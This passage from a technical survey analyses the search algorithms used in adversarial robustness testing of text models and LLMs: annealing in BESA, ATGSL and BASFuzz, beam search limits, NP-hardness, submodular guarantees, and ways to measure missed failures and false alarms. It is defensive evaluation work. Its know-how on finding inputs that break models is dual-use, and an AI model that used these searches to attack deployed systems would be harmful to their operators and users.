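Yang and colleagues credit annealing with the gain, but their settings make this doubtful. The temperature starts at 1,000, and the search ends when it falls below 50. The cooling rule divides it by 2, then by 3, then by 4, so the search runs at only three temperatures: 1,000, 500 and 167. In one step, y can rise by at most 1.01, which happens if the probability goes from 0 to 1 and one more word changes. Even at the lowest temperature, the search would accept that rise with probability exp(−1.01/167), or 99.4%. It accepts ordinary rises more than 99.9% of the time.

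The acceptance test has almost no effect, so what matters is the order in which BESA tries the words. At the first temperature it can change only the top-ranked word. At the second it draws at random from the next four words, and at the third from positions three to nine. It never restores a word it has replaced, and it stops at the first failure. It can change at most nine words.

Skipping a word in the ranking may well contribute to the higher success rate, and so may the ranking method. BESA ranks each word by the effect of its best substitute, which takes many queries, while BAE ranks each word by the effect of deleting it.

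Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning*, chose a much lower temperature. Their method, ATGSL-SA, takes substitutes from WordNet and from HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning. At each of up to 20 steps it picks a random position, inserts the best substitute there, and applies the annealing rule to

s = P(correct label) + 0.01 × number of changed words + 0.1 × (1 − similarity to the seed).

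The temperature starts at .1 and cannot drop below .01. The search accepts a text that scores .05 worse with probability 61% at the starting temperature and 0.7% at the lowest, so the acceptance rule does favour better texts. The cooling rule also includes a term that pushes the temperature up when a new text is closer in meaning to the seed than the current one is. This is meant to keep the search from settling too early.

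ATGSL-SA had a higher success rate than BESA in all 20 combinations of dataset and model, by between 0.3 and 7.5 percentage points. With BERT on MR, ATGSL-SA succeeded on 94.1% and BESA on 93.2%, and both changed 11.3% of the words. In Yang and colleagues' own test on MR, BESA had succeeded on 97.9%, which is 4.7 points higher and a much larger difference than the one between the two methods. Li and colleagues used their own implementation of BESA and allowed every method at most 20 replacements. ATGSL-SA and BESA also draw on different substitutes, so the lower temperature may not explain the improvement.

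Li and colleagues then trained BERT on 40,000 successful texts from ATGSL-SA to propose similar replacements. On MR, the resulting method, ATGSL-BM, succeeded on 97.4% of the texts with 43 queries on average, compared with 94.1% and 72 queries for annealing. On the long IMDB reviews, its success rate was slightly lower than annealing's, at 94.3% against 95.4%. Training for the MR test took 19,652 seconds, more than twice as long as the whole annealing run, so the reduction in queries outweighs the training time only over many tests.

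When the annealing rule accepts a worse text, a third version, ATGSL-FUSION, discards that text and continues from a new one written by the trained model. This version had the highest success rate on MR with BERT, 98.9%, and used 87 queries.

### The BASFuzz loop

BASFuzz applies simulated annealing to a beam of texts. Xiao and colleagues argue that beam search with a fixed width can settle too early on the texts that scored well at the start, while annealing follows a single path and so may miss good sequences of edits elsewhere. They expect the beam to explore several paths at once and annealing to stop the search from discarding weaker paths too soon.

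The program ranks the words of the instruction and the text once, then changes one word per round. The search tries to raise the negative BLEU of the model's translation, written L in the formulas below.

The program ranks words by how much L rises when it masks each one. The formula also includes a softmax weight like the one in ABS, but neither weight affects the order.

In each round, the program generates candidates by replacing the next word in the ranking. It tries each of the word's 10 substitutes in every text of the beam, so a beam of three texts gives 30 candidates. It then queries the model with each candidate. The original word is not among the substitutes, so every candidate changes the word.

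**Annealing filter.** For each candidate I′, the program calculates

ΔL = L(I′) − L(I_orig),

where I_orig is the unchanged seed with its instruction. A candidate passes for certain if ΔL is positive, and otherwise with probability exp(ΔL/T). After t rounds the temperature is

T(t) = T(0) / (1 + γ · ln(1 + t)),

with T(0) = 1 and a cooling factor γ of 0.3. The program then updates I*, the best text so far. If a failing input is among the texts that passed, it returns I* and stops.

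**Entropy-based beam width.** The program divides each text's L by the sum of all the L values, which gives shares p_j that add up to one. From these it computes the entropy H = −Σ p_j · log(p_j), a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. The new width is

b_new = max(b_min, min(b_max, b · (1 + H/b_max), b + σ)).

The width starts at 2 and must stay between b_min = 2 and b_max = 6. With σ = 1, it can grow by at most one per round.

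**Probabilistic elitism.** Ordinary elitism always carries the best text over to the next round. BASFuzz does so with probability

p_e = 0.9 + 0.1 · p*, where p* = exp(L(I*)) / Σ exp(L(I_i)).

When the program keeps I*, it reduces b by one, because I* has taken a place.

The program fills the remaining places by sampling from the other texts without replacement, using weights similar to those in p*. Texts with a lower BLEU score are more likely to be chosen, but none is guaranteed a place. The loop then moves to the next word and ends when no ranked words are left.

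Suppose, for example, that the seed has a BLEU of .50 and the search is in its second round, at a temperature of .83, with only six candidates. Their BLEU values are .35, .42, .48, .50, .55 and .70. The first four are no worse than the seed, so they pass. The fifth passes with probability 94% and the sixth with probability 79%.

If all six pass, their entropy is 1.77, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six texts. The formula gives a width of 2 × (1 + 1.77/6) = 2.59, which rounds to 3. If the candidate with .35 is the best text so far, it has a 92% chance of keeping its place. The program then draws two of the other five. In the first draw, the text with .42 has a 22% chance of being picked and the text with .70 has a 17% chance, although the latter is much worse than the seed.

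### What the printed formulas imply

The example suggests that annealing and sampling select only weakly, and the formulas support this. The deductions below come from the paper's text, and the program that Xiao and colleagues released may calculate some of these quantities differently.

#### The filter

Ordinary annealing can move to a worse neighbour only through its acceptance rule. Beam search needs no such rule, because it fills its places with the best new texts even if all of them are worse than the old ones. A filter placed before that selection can only remove candidates, so it cannot admit a text that beam search would have excluded. If BASFuzz keeps weaker texts, the weighted sampling is responsible.

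The filter also removes few candidates, because it compares them with the seed rather than with the current text. Suppose the seed has a BLEU of .60 and the search has found a text with .30. A substitution that raises BLEU back to .55 undoes most of that progress. Ordinary annealing would treat it as a loss of .25, but BASFuzz treats it as an improvement of .05 over the seed and always lets it pass.

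Candidates worse than the seed usually pass as well, because the temperature starts high and falls slowly:

| Rounds completed | Temperature | Chance to pass: BLEU .05 above the seed's | Chance to pass: BLEU .20 above the seed's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | .65 | 93% | 74% |
| 20 | .52 | 91% | 68% |
| 100 | .42 | 89% | 62% |

At a temperature of .1, the search would accept a loss of .05 with 61% probability. It would need about 10 trillion rounds to reach that temperature, but it runs at most one round per changeable word.

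The filter saves no queries in the current round, because the program has to query the model with a candidate to calculate its BLEU. Any saving would have to come from better texts in later rounds.

#### The sampling weights

The weight of a text is exp(−BLEU). A text with a BLEU of .2, a borderline failure, is only e^0.4 = 1.49 times as likely to be drawn as one with .6, which may be a decent translation. A perfect match with the reference, at 1.0, still has 45% of the weight of a text at .2. Dividing BLEU by a temperature of .05 in the exponent would raise the ratio from 1.49 to almost 3,000.

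#### The beam width

The width formula alone cannot narrow the beam, because entropy is never negative, apart from a negligible rounding term in the formula, and the factor 1 + H/b_max is therefore at least 1. The stated purpose of this step is to widen the beam when the texts differ and narrow it when they become alike.

The formula also responds to differences in the wrong direction, because the beam grows faster when the scores are alike. Entropy is highest when all texts have the same BLEU and therefore equal shares. Two texts with shares of .50 each have an entropy of .69, while shares of .25 and .75 give .56.

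Only the elitism step can reduce b, and its effect depends on how one reads the pseudocode. Suppose nearly all candidates pass with similar scores and the program rounds the width to the nearest whole number. If the subtraction applies only to the current round's sampling, the width grows from 2 to 6 in four rounds. If the program carries the reduced b into the next round, as in the printed pseudocode, the beam stays at three texts as long as the program keeps I*, and can grow only after rounds in which I* is not kept.

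#### Where the selection comes from

That leaves elitism as the main source of selection between rounds. Its probability, p_e, is high enough to matter but hardly depends on the scores. With six texts in the sum, including I*, p_e always lies between 91.7% and 93.1%, because it includes a fixed term of 0.9.

Suppose 30 candidates compete for three places, and the best has a BLEU of .25 while the others have .55. A uniform random draw would keep the best one 10% of the time, and weighted sampling alone would keep it 13% of the time. Elitism raises this to just over 90%. Even if the program drops that candidate, it still has the text stored as I* and can bring it back in the next round.

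Elitism is also the only way to skip a word. If no substitute for the second word improves on the best text from the first round, that text can return to the beam with its second word unchanged. The third round then produces texts that differ from the seed in their first and third words. Yang and colleagues had used annealing to reach the same kind of text.

On this reading, BASFuzz is close to a ranked greedy search that nearly always keeps its best text and adds a few others chosen almost at random. These others can still be useful because each provides 10 more candidates per round, any of which may fail. But the loop lacks the move from AB to B that made annealing useful in the four-word example. With one substitute per word, it would find BC only if the ranking put B and C in the first two places.

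The conclusion depends on the scale of BLEU. The failure threshold of 0.2 implies a range from 0 to 1, but some software reports BLEU from 0 to 100. If the program used the larger scale in the exponents, the filter and the sampling would both be strict. After 20 rounds, a candidate five points worse than the seed would pass less than 0.01% of the time. In the paper's ablation, the success rate was lower without annealing, so either the program differs from the printed formulas or the version without annealing lacked something besides this filter.

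The three methods differ widely in how their temperature compares with the losses they meet:

| Method | Temperature | Loss measured against | Chance of accepting a loss of .05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BESA | 1,000 to 167 | current text | over 99.9% |
| ATGSL-SA | starts at .1, at least .01 | current text | 61% at .1, 0.7% at .01 |
| BASFuzz | 1, falling to .52 after 20 rounds | seed | 95%, falling to 91% |

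Only ATGSL-SA has a temperature low enough for its acceptance rule to reject many ordinary losses. Before a run, a tester can sample a few dozen single-word swaps and set the starting temperature to about the size of the typical loss. The search then starts out accepting a typical loss about 37% of the time.

### Other ways to keep weaker texts

A beam can retain weaker texts without a temperature, and several methods from 2026 do this with simpler rules. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a white-box search that rewrites texts to make them harder to translate. In each round it keeps the 50 candidates with the lowest loss, the quantity it minimises, and adds 15 drawn at random from a wider pool. The best texts therefore make up about three quarters of the beam, and the random ones prevent the search from settling too early. BASFuzz reserves only one place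 in its beam for a top text.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses a beam of 16 to test models that rank or score texts. Up to 8 places can go to candidates from the previous step, which serves the same purpose as elitism in BASFuzz but protects several texts at once. The search tests 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all. With smaller budgets, the models could look more robust than they are. A budget of that size is realistic for small scoring models, but at BASFuzz's rate of 1.9 seconds per query, a single seed would take almost three days.

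For models that process program code, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) combines greedy search with a limited number of unhelpful moves. The search renames variables and other identifiers. If a new name does not improve the score, the search keeps it anyway and continues from there. It stops after a set number of such moves in a row and returns the best version found. Unlike annealing, this rule ignores how much a move worsens the score, so it needs no temperature, and the tester only chooses how many unhelpful moves to allow.

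*SA-FGSM* uses simulated annealing in a two-stage method for white-box robustness tests. Annealing first searches the possible input changes for a promising region, and a gradient-based step then completes the attack. The roles of the two techniques are clearer than in BASFuzz because each has its own stage. Because SA-FGSM needs the model's gradient, it does not carry over directly to black-box tests of LLM software.

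*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) proposes a different combination as future work, in which a genetic algorithm tests several substitutes each time it replaces a word and keeps the best one. Without this local search, the genetic algorithm already needs two to eight times as many queries as the methods it was compared with, so the local search would have to save more queries than it adds.

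The value of annealing can also depend on the oracle. In preliminary tests of prompt search, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that annealing made the search more varied. Its success rates were competitive under a simple check of how the output began, but it brought little benefit when a stricter judge assessed the output's meaning.

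## Why no heuristic guarantees the best input, and how to measure the shortfall

The *global optimum* is the highest-scoring input in the search space. The *optimality gap* is the difference between its score and the best score a search found. In the four-word example, greedy search reached .40 and the global optimum, BC, scores .60, so the gap is .20. A tester can calculate this gap because the space contains only 15 inputs. For most real seeds, nobody knows the global optimum, and no practical search can guarantee a small gap for every model.

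### Why the general problem is hard

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that it is *NP-hard* to find the set of at most m word changes that maximises the probability of a chosen label. A method that solved every case of an NP-hard problem quickly would also solve many other problems for which no quick method is known, including some in scheduling and routing.

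The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. In a toy example, a seed has four words with one substitute each, and the swaps add 3, 7, 12 and 14 to a running total s. The model's score is 1/(1 + (s − 19)²), which reaches 1 only when s is exactly 19. Greedy search starts with 14, the closest to 19. From there it can reach 17 or 21, which both score .20, and every further swap lowers the score. The best input uses 7 and 12. With four words, a tester can try all 15 combinations of swaps, but a method that quickly found the best input for every model of this kind, at any length, would also quickly solve every subset-sum problem.

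Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a version with no limit on the number of changes. Their task is a special case of choosing items from several groups, with a cap on the number from each. The general problem is also NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case, and a particular model may be easy to search. If every swap added a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others, the best input would use the best substitute for each word. Some white-box methods in effect assume this. They replace the model with a linear approximation around the seed and solve that simpler problem exactly, but the solution can be a poor input for the real model, as it often was when Lei and colleagues tested one such method on a convolutional network, an older type of classifier. Allowed to change 20% of the words, the method found failures for 12.8% of news articles, 3.4% of emails and 9.1%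 of Yelp reviews. Their own method uses the gradient only to pick five words at a time, then queries the model with combinations of substitutes for those words. It succeeded on 45.4%, 45.3% and 55.9%, respectively.

Black-box testers face another limit, which would remain even with an infinitely fast computer. Each query reveals the score of only one input. For any untried input, some possible model gives the same answers to all earlier queries but fails on that input. Without assumptions about the model, testers can therefore be certain of finding the best input only by querying all (T + 1)^W − 1 inputs. Heuristics do well when their assumptions hold, for instance that swaps which help separately also help together.

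### How decoys defeat a beam

Beam search permanently discards candidates, so for any beam width b, some seed exists on which it misses the only failure. For example, a seed could have b + 2 changeable words, each with one substitute. Of these swaps, b are decoys that score .30 alone. The other two, X and Y, score .10 alone but .90 together, and every other combination scores .35.

After the first round, the beam contains only the b decoys. Since the search never restores a word, every later text contains at least one decoy. The failing input, XY, contains none, so the search cannot reach it. A beam of width b + 1 would keep X or Y and find the failure, but with one more decoy, that beam would miss it too.

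At TextAttack's default beam width of 8, ten words are enough for this construction. The search can use up to 370 queries and still miss a failure that a tester would find by trying all 1,023 inputs.

The beam width needed for a guarantee soon becomes impractical. A seed of 20 words with 10 substitutes each has 200 single-swap texts. If X and Y have the two lowest scores among them, the beam must keep 199 texts to be sure of including one. If the failure takes three swaps and no pair of them looks promising, the beam may have to keep 18,998 of the 19,000 two-swap texts. The next round would query nearly all of the 1.14 million three-swap texts.

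BASFuzz fills its beam by random selection, so a weak candidate has some chance of surviving, though that chance can be small. A beam of eight texts drawn uniformly from the 200 would include X or Y about 8% of the time.

### When annealing converges

Simulated annealing does have a convergence theorem. It depends on the *depth* of a local optimum, the smallest drop below that optimum's score that a search must accept to reach a better input. In the altered four-word example, where every text with three or four swaps scores .30, a search at AB (.35) can reach BC through B (.25) or ABC (.30). The smaller drop is through ABC, so the depth of AB is .35 − .30 = .05.

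Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, considered temperatures of the form

T(t) = c / log(1 + t),

where t is the number of steps. As t grows, the probability that the search is at a global optimum tends to 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local optimum that is not global. In the altered example, that means c must be at least .05.

A short argument in the National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) makes this condition plausible. An endless run makes infinitely many attempts to leave a local optimum of depth d, and each succeeds with a probability of about exp(−d/T). With this schedule, the probability equals

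(1 + t)^(−d/c).

If c = d, the probabilities of escape on successive attempts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the search keeps escaping, but the expected number of escapes in a million attempts is only about 13. If c is half of d, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 0.64, so the search may stay at the local optimum forever.

The common schedule that multiplies the temperature by a constant such as .9 cools too fast for the theorem, whatever the starting temperature. BASFuzz cools more slowly. Its temperature is 1/(1 + 0.3 · ln(1 + t)), which approaches 3.3/ln(1 + t) in a long run, so c is about 1/0.3 = 3.3. On a score with a range of 1, no local optimum can be deeper than 1. From the fourth round on, the temperature is above 1/ln(1 + t), so the cooling is slow enough. (If the program measured BLEU from 0 to 100, a c of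 3.3 would cover only local optima up to 3.3 points deep.)

BASFuzz still has no guarantee, because the theorem concerns an endless search that can return to earlier choices. BASFuzz stops after one pass over the ranked words and never edits a word twice. It also measures losses against the seed instead of the current text. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their workflow "can only approximate global optima", a limitation they attribute to all heuristic search.

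A search that met the conditions would be too slow for an LLM. Testers do not know the depth of the deepest local optimum in advance, so the safe choice for a score between 0 and 1 is c = 1. The temperature then falls to .05 only after 485 million steps, or about 29 years at 1.9 seconds per query. Eventual success is also a weak guarantee, because a program that draws test inputs at random forever and stores the best one will eventually find the global optimum too.

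### Guarantees for scores with diminishing returns

Stronger guarantees exist for *submodular* scores, in which a swap never adds more to the score when other swaps are already in place. Formally, let X be a set of swaps, Y a larger set that contains X, and e a swap outside Y. The score f is submodular if, in every such case,

f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y).

A score is *monotone* if adding a swap never lowers it.

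#### The bound for greedy search

Suppose a search may choose any m items, and the best choice raises the score by G. With diminishing returns, the separate gains of those m items add up to at least G, so at least one of them gains G/m or more. Greedy search takes the item with the largest gain, which closes at least 1/m of the gap to the best score. The same reasoning applies to the remaining gap in each later round. After m rounds, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the gap remains. This is always less than 1/e, so greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. The guarantee is 75% for two items and 67% for five.

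In Lei and colleagues' version, the items are words, and f(S) is the best score the search can reach by changing only the words in S. This makes f monotone by definition, because the search can always leave a word as it is. But calculating f for a set of five words with 10 substitutes each takes up to 161,050 queries. Ordinary greedy search avoids this by fixing each substitute as soon as it chooses it.

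Liu and colleagues cite the 63% bound for a greedy search that chooses substitutes one at a time, with at most one per word. The limit of one per word lowers the guarantee to one half. Suppose the first word has substitutes a and b, and the second word has substitute c. The seed scores 0. Alone, a scores .41, and b and c each score .40. Together, a and c score .41, while b and c score .80. The gain from adding a substitute never increases as the set grows. Greedy search takes a first, which rules out b, and ends at .41, or 51% of the optimal .80.

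Even when a bound of this kind holds, it may not guarantee a failure. With two labels, a failing input has to score above .5. A guarantee of 63% of the global optimum ensures this only if that optimum is above .79. A guarantee of half the optimum can never ensure it, because no score exceeds 1.

#### Which models qualify

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks:

- A convolutional network without dropout or the final softmax step that turns its output into probabilities. The groups of words that it reads must not overlap, its output weights must not be negative, and every allowed substitute must raise the response of every filter or leave it unchanged.
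- A recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, with a memory of a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must rise ever more slowly or level off. The common ReLU function does not qualify, since its slope increases at zero.

The networks in the experiments are outside these limits. One is an LSTM with 512 hidden units, and the other is a convolutional network that uses dropout during the tests.

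The softmax step alone can break submodularity. Suppose each of two swaps adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of the wrong label, which start at −3. The probability of the wrong label rises from .047 to .119 and then to .269. The second swap raises the probability about twice as much as the first, although the two do not interact inside the model. Greedy search would still choose the same texts whether it compared probabilities or log-odds, so a failed test for submodularity does not prove that greedy search will do badly.

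Real interactions also occur. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a swap to "get" raises the probability of the wrong label by 12% on the original text and by 18% after a swap to "cinema". These are relative increases in very small probabilities, so they are almost the same as relative increases in odds, and the softmax step cannot explain the difference. The model was BERT, a transformer like today's LLMs.

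They then checked the scores of 300 seeds for submodularity, 100 for each of three models. Only one seed passed, for a BiLSTM (a recurrent network), and none of the 100 seeds for BERT did. A single small violation is enough to fail the check, but the results still mean that the 63% bound cannot be assumed for transformers.

BLEU, the basis of the score in BASFuzz, can produce even larger jumps. Suppose a ten-word translation shares 8 of its single words, 4 of its two-word sequences, 2 of its three-word sequences and 1 of its four-word sequences with a reference of the same length. Its BLEU is .34. Because BLEU multiplies these four proportions, it falls to 0 without smoothing if one more edit removes the last shared four-word sequence. An edit that has little effect early in the search can therefore have a very large effect later.

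#### The bound for local search

Liu and colleagues also propose a local search that is guaranteed to end at a local optimum. In each round it tests adding a swap, undoing one, or exchanging one for another, and makes the change that raises the score most. It stops when no change raises the score. In the example with a, b and c, it stops at a, because no single change raises the score above .41.

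If the score is submodular, either this local optimum or the set of all unused substitutes scores at least a third of the global optimum. The algorithm therefore also scores the unused substitutes, if they form a valid text, and returns the better of the two. In the example, the unused substitutes b and c together give the best text, which scores .80. If some word has more than two substitutes, the unused ones cannot form a valid text, and the local optimum scores at least half the global optimum.

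For other scores, the bound includes a penalty. This penalty is the largest amount by which the effect of two swaps together can exceed the sum of their separate effects, multiplied by a count of possible combinations. For example, if a seed has 20 words with 10 substitutes each, and the local and global optimum each contain five swaps with none in common, the multiplier is 970. An excess of .001 then makes the penalty about .97, and the guaranteed score falls to about .015 even if the global optimum scores 1.

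Taken literally, the definitions cause another problem, because the proof also requires scores for sets that contain two substitutes for the same word, and Liu and colleagues set these scores to zero. Suppose that replacing "love" with "like" scores .40. Adding either "favor" or "adore" for the same word then lowers the score by .40, but adding both lowers it by .40 in total, not .80. The excess is therefore at least .40, which makes the bound useless. They report a bound close to .5 for BERT on the one movie review they tested, so they presumably left such sets out of the calculation.

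In practice, the algorithm found failures for 92.9% of seeds on MR movie reviews with BERT, in TextFooler's search space, compared with 78.6% for greedy search with a ranking. But it used 614 queries on average instead of 128. The greedy search therefore missed an existing failure for at least 14% of the seeds. When Liu and colleagues restricted the algorithm to adding swaps, its success rates were consistently lower, which suggests that undoing and exchanging swaps accounts for part of the improvement.

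*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents *HydraText*, an evolutionary method that makes the same three kinds of change at random. HydraText can stop early once it has visited every neighbour of its best text. If it stops for this reason without finding a failure, the tester knows that none of those neighbours is a failure either, but there may still be failures more than one step away. A text with two swaps, on a seed of 20 words with 10 substitutes each, has 560 neighbours to check.

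### Measuring the gap

Testers can often measure or bound the gap for a particular model and set of seeds, even though no theorem guarantees that it is small.

#### Trying every input

Strict constraints can make a search space small enough to enumerate. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) examined the counter-fitted word embeddings that many tests use. Under the constraints that Yoo and colleagues had applied, a substitute must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word. The 65,713 words in the vocabulary have an average of 0.72 substitutes that meet this threshold. Most words have none, and those with any have 2.63 on average. These counts are upper limits, because further constraints on part of speech and sentence similarity remove some candidates.

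With 2.63 substitutes per word, each replaceable word offers 3.63 options, which gives these totals:

| Replaceable words | Test inputs | Time at 1.9 seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 630 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | about 30,000 | 16 hours |
| 10 | about 400,000 | 9 days |
| 15 | about 250 million | 15 years |

The averages imply that about 27% of the words in the vocabulary have a neighbour. If texts were typical of the vocabulary, a 20-word text would contain five or six such words, few enough for a tester to try every combination of replacements. Some recent tests already use enough candidates to do this. The 131,000 candidates per seed in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* would cover every combination for nine such words.

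Berger and colleagues also report that full greedy search on movie reviews used 35 queries on average with the constraints and 1,112 without them. Its success rate was 20.6% with the constraints and 100% without them. When constraints make the space this small, a search may find no adversarial input simply because the space contains none.

Enumeration gives both the exact gap in score and the search's *hit rate*, the share of breakable seeds for which the search finds a failure. If enumeration shows that 50 of 200 seeds have a failing input, and beam search finds one for 44 of them, its success rate is 22% of all seeds but its hit rate is 88% of the breakable ones. The hit rate is more useful to testers who only want to know which seeds can fail, since a gap in score no longer matters to them once the search has found a failure.

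A hit rate measured on small search spaces may overestimate the hit rate on large ones, which contain more decoys and more combinations. To include longer texts, a tester can let a few randomly chosen words of a long seed vary, keep the rest fixed, and run both the search and the enumeration on this reduced space.

A tester can also enumerate only the inputs with few changes. A seed of 20 words with 10 substitutes for each word has 1.16 million test inputs with up to three changes. On a small classifier, a tester could run all of them and establish whether any failure exists within three changes, even though the full space is far too large to enumerate.

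#### Certified bounds

A *certified bound* is a mathematical limit on the score of every input in the search space, calculated from the model's weights. Suppose a simple model adds up evidence for the wrong label and outputs that label when the total is above 0. The seed's total is −2.0, and the best substitutes for its three changeable words add 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. No combination can bring the total above −0.2, so none produces the wrong label, and the tester does not have to query any of them.

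For networks with several layers, a standard technique is *interval bound propagation*. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each number that represents a word, wide enough to cover all the word's allowed substitutes. From these it calculates limits for the numbers in each later layer, up to the output. If the upper limit on every wrong label's score is below the lower limit on the correct label's score, no allowed substitution can change the answer.

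The limits are always valid but often too wide, because the calculation treats related values as independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, the technique gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. This excess width can accumulate from layer to layer. The technique therefore works best on small networks, especially ones trained to keep the limits narrow, and its limits for an LLM are usually too wide to be useful. It also requires the model's weights, which black-box testers do not have.

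When a useful certified bound is available, it limits how much a search could have missed. Suppose a search finds failures for 30 of 100 seeds, and certified bounds rule out failures for 55 others. Then between 30 and 45 seeds are breakable, so the search missed at most 15. For a single seed, the gap between the best score found and the true maximum is at most the certified upper bound minus the best score found.

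#### Running a much larger search

For large models and large spaces, the remaining option is to repeat the search with a far larger budget or a stronger method. Any additional failures show that the original search missed something. Yoo and colleagues ran several methods on BERT in identical search spaces with no query limit:

| Method | Yelp, WordNet synonyms: success | Queries | MR, strict embedding constraints: success | Queries |
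|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with mask ranking | 55.3% | 232 | 17.8% | 28 |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

On the Yelp reviews, the particle swarm's success rate was 19.6 percentage points higher than ranked greedy search's, so greedy search missed a failure for at least 19.6% of all seeds. The true figure may be higher, because success was still rising with the method that used the most queries. On the short MR reviews, beam search and the particle swarm reached the same success rate, although the swarm used 14 times as many queries. This suggests that few breakable seeds remained.

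However, several search methods can reach similar success rates and still miss failures that another method finds. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Berger and colleagues report success rates under strict constraints of 19.9% for full greedy search, 20.1% for beam search and 20.0% for particle swarm. Their own method, which estimates a direction of improvement from nearby words, reached 21.2%.

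A tester can run a larger search on only a sample of seeds, such as 50 drawn at random from those on which the ordinary search failed, and give each one a hundred times the budget. If the larger search fails on all 50, then with 95% confidence it would succeed on fewer than 6% of the remaining seeds. This figure applies only to the larger search, which may also miss inputs that work.

When a search from one seed finds no failure on a model, a tester can also try inputs from the same seed that made other models fail. Each takes only one query. On the three translation datasets, Xiao and colleagues found that between 84% and 90% of the failing inputs BASFuzz generated for Phi-4 also counted as failures on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Between 49% and 66% of those generated for Llama 3 also counted as failures on Phi-4.

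### When a search finds nothing

A failed search does not show that a model is robust. On German-to-English translation with the 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5, a greedy baseline built by Xiao and colleagues found failures for 2.3% of seeds, while BASFuzz found them for 80.2%. The two programs may differ in more than their search method, but they tested the same model. A tester who had only the greedy baseline might have concluded that the model is robust to small changes in wording for almost 98% of inputs.

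Many unsuccessful queries also do not rule out a large number of failing inputs. If 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a search space include no failure, the share of failing inputs is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If each word in a 20-word seed can be kept or replaced with one of 10 substitutes, that share still allows about 2 × 10¹⁸ failing inputs. This bound does not apply to a heuristic search, because it does not draw its inputs at random.

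A tester can instead report that a particular search found no failure within a given budget and set of edits, along with that search's hit rate on seeds with few enough possible edits to enumerate. If the search finds failures for 30% of seeds and has a hit rate of 90%, the best estimate of the share of seeds that can be broken is about 33%. The true share is probably higher if the hit rate was measured on smaller search spaces than the ones under test.

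## Checking that the inputs found are real failures

A search returns any input that its oracle counts as a failure, including those counted by mistake. If an edit turns a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, a classifier is right to change its label, but an oracle that compares the new label with the old one records a failure. A stronger search finds more of these false failures as well as more real ones, so testers have to check the inputs before they compare success rates.

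False failures make up a larger share of the counted failures when the model is more robust. Suppose that 10 of 100 edited texts have changed their meaning, and the model correctly changes its answer on 9 of them. If it also gives a wrong answer on 18 of the other 90, the oracle counts 27 failures, a third of them false. A more robust model might correctly change its answer on the same 9 texts but be wrong on only 1 of the other 90. The oracle then counts 10 failures, 9 of them false.

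In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words by hand to mislead a classifier. The original sentiment survived in 90% of the texts that failed to mislead it, but in only 58% of those that succeeded. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues ran greedy search on four film reviews, the search replaced more words as the score rose, and the computed similarity to the seed fell.

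### How a counted failure can be false

An edit that changes a model's label may also have changed the text's meaning, so the new label may not be a failure. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a review in which TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the edited text negative. In another review, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the label changed from negative to positive.

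The edit may also have broken the grammar, as when "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". Whether the failure is still real depends on the purpose of the test. Software for the public has to handle clumsy sentences, so a tester may want to keep them. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) kept texts with typing errors in its benchmark as long as readers still agreed on the label. A tester who claims that the inputs look natural cannot keep inputs with such errors.

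An oracle can raise a false alarm when generated text is acceptable but worded differently from what the oracle checks for. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*, found such false alarms in English-to-Chinese translation. For example, "shang wei" and "hai mei you" both mean "not yet" but share no characters.

Finally, the model may already have failed on the seed. Wang and colleagues avoid this by dividing the number of failures by the number of seeds the model got right. The expected label can also be doubtful. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), readers disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of unedited texts.

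### The translation oracle in BASFuzz

BASFuzz applies its BLEU threshold of 0.2 using a translation of the original sentence as the reference, but its edits can replace a word with a broader or narrower term. Xiao and colleagues give "vehicle" and "car" as an example. If an edit changes "vehicle" to "car", a faithful translation uses the word for "car", while the reference still uses the word for "vehicle".

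The following invented examples show how the oracle can go wrong in both directions:

| Reference | Output | Translation is | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old vehicle was parked in front of the station | The old vehicle was standing outside the station | correct | .32 |
| the same | The old car was standing outside the station | correct for the edited sentence | 0 |
| Under these conditions the party may terminate the contract | Under these conditions the party must terminate the contract | seriously wrong | .60 |

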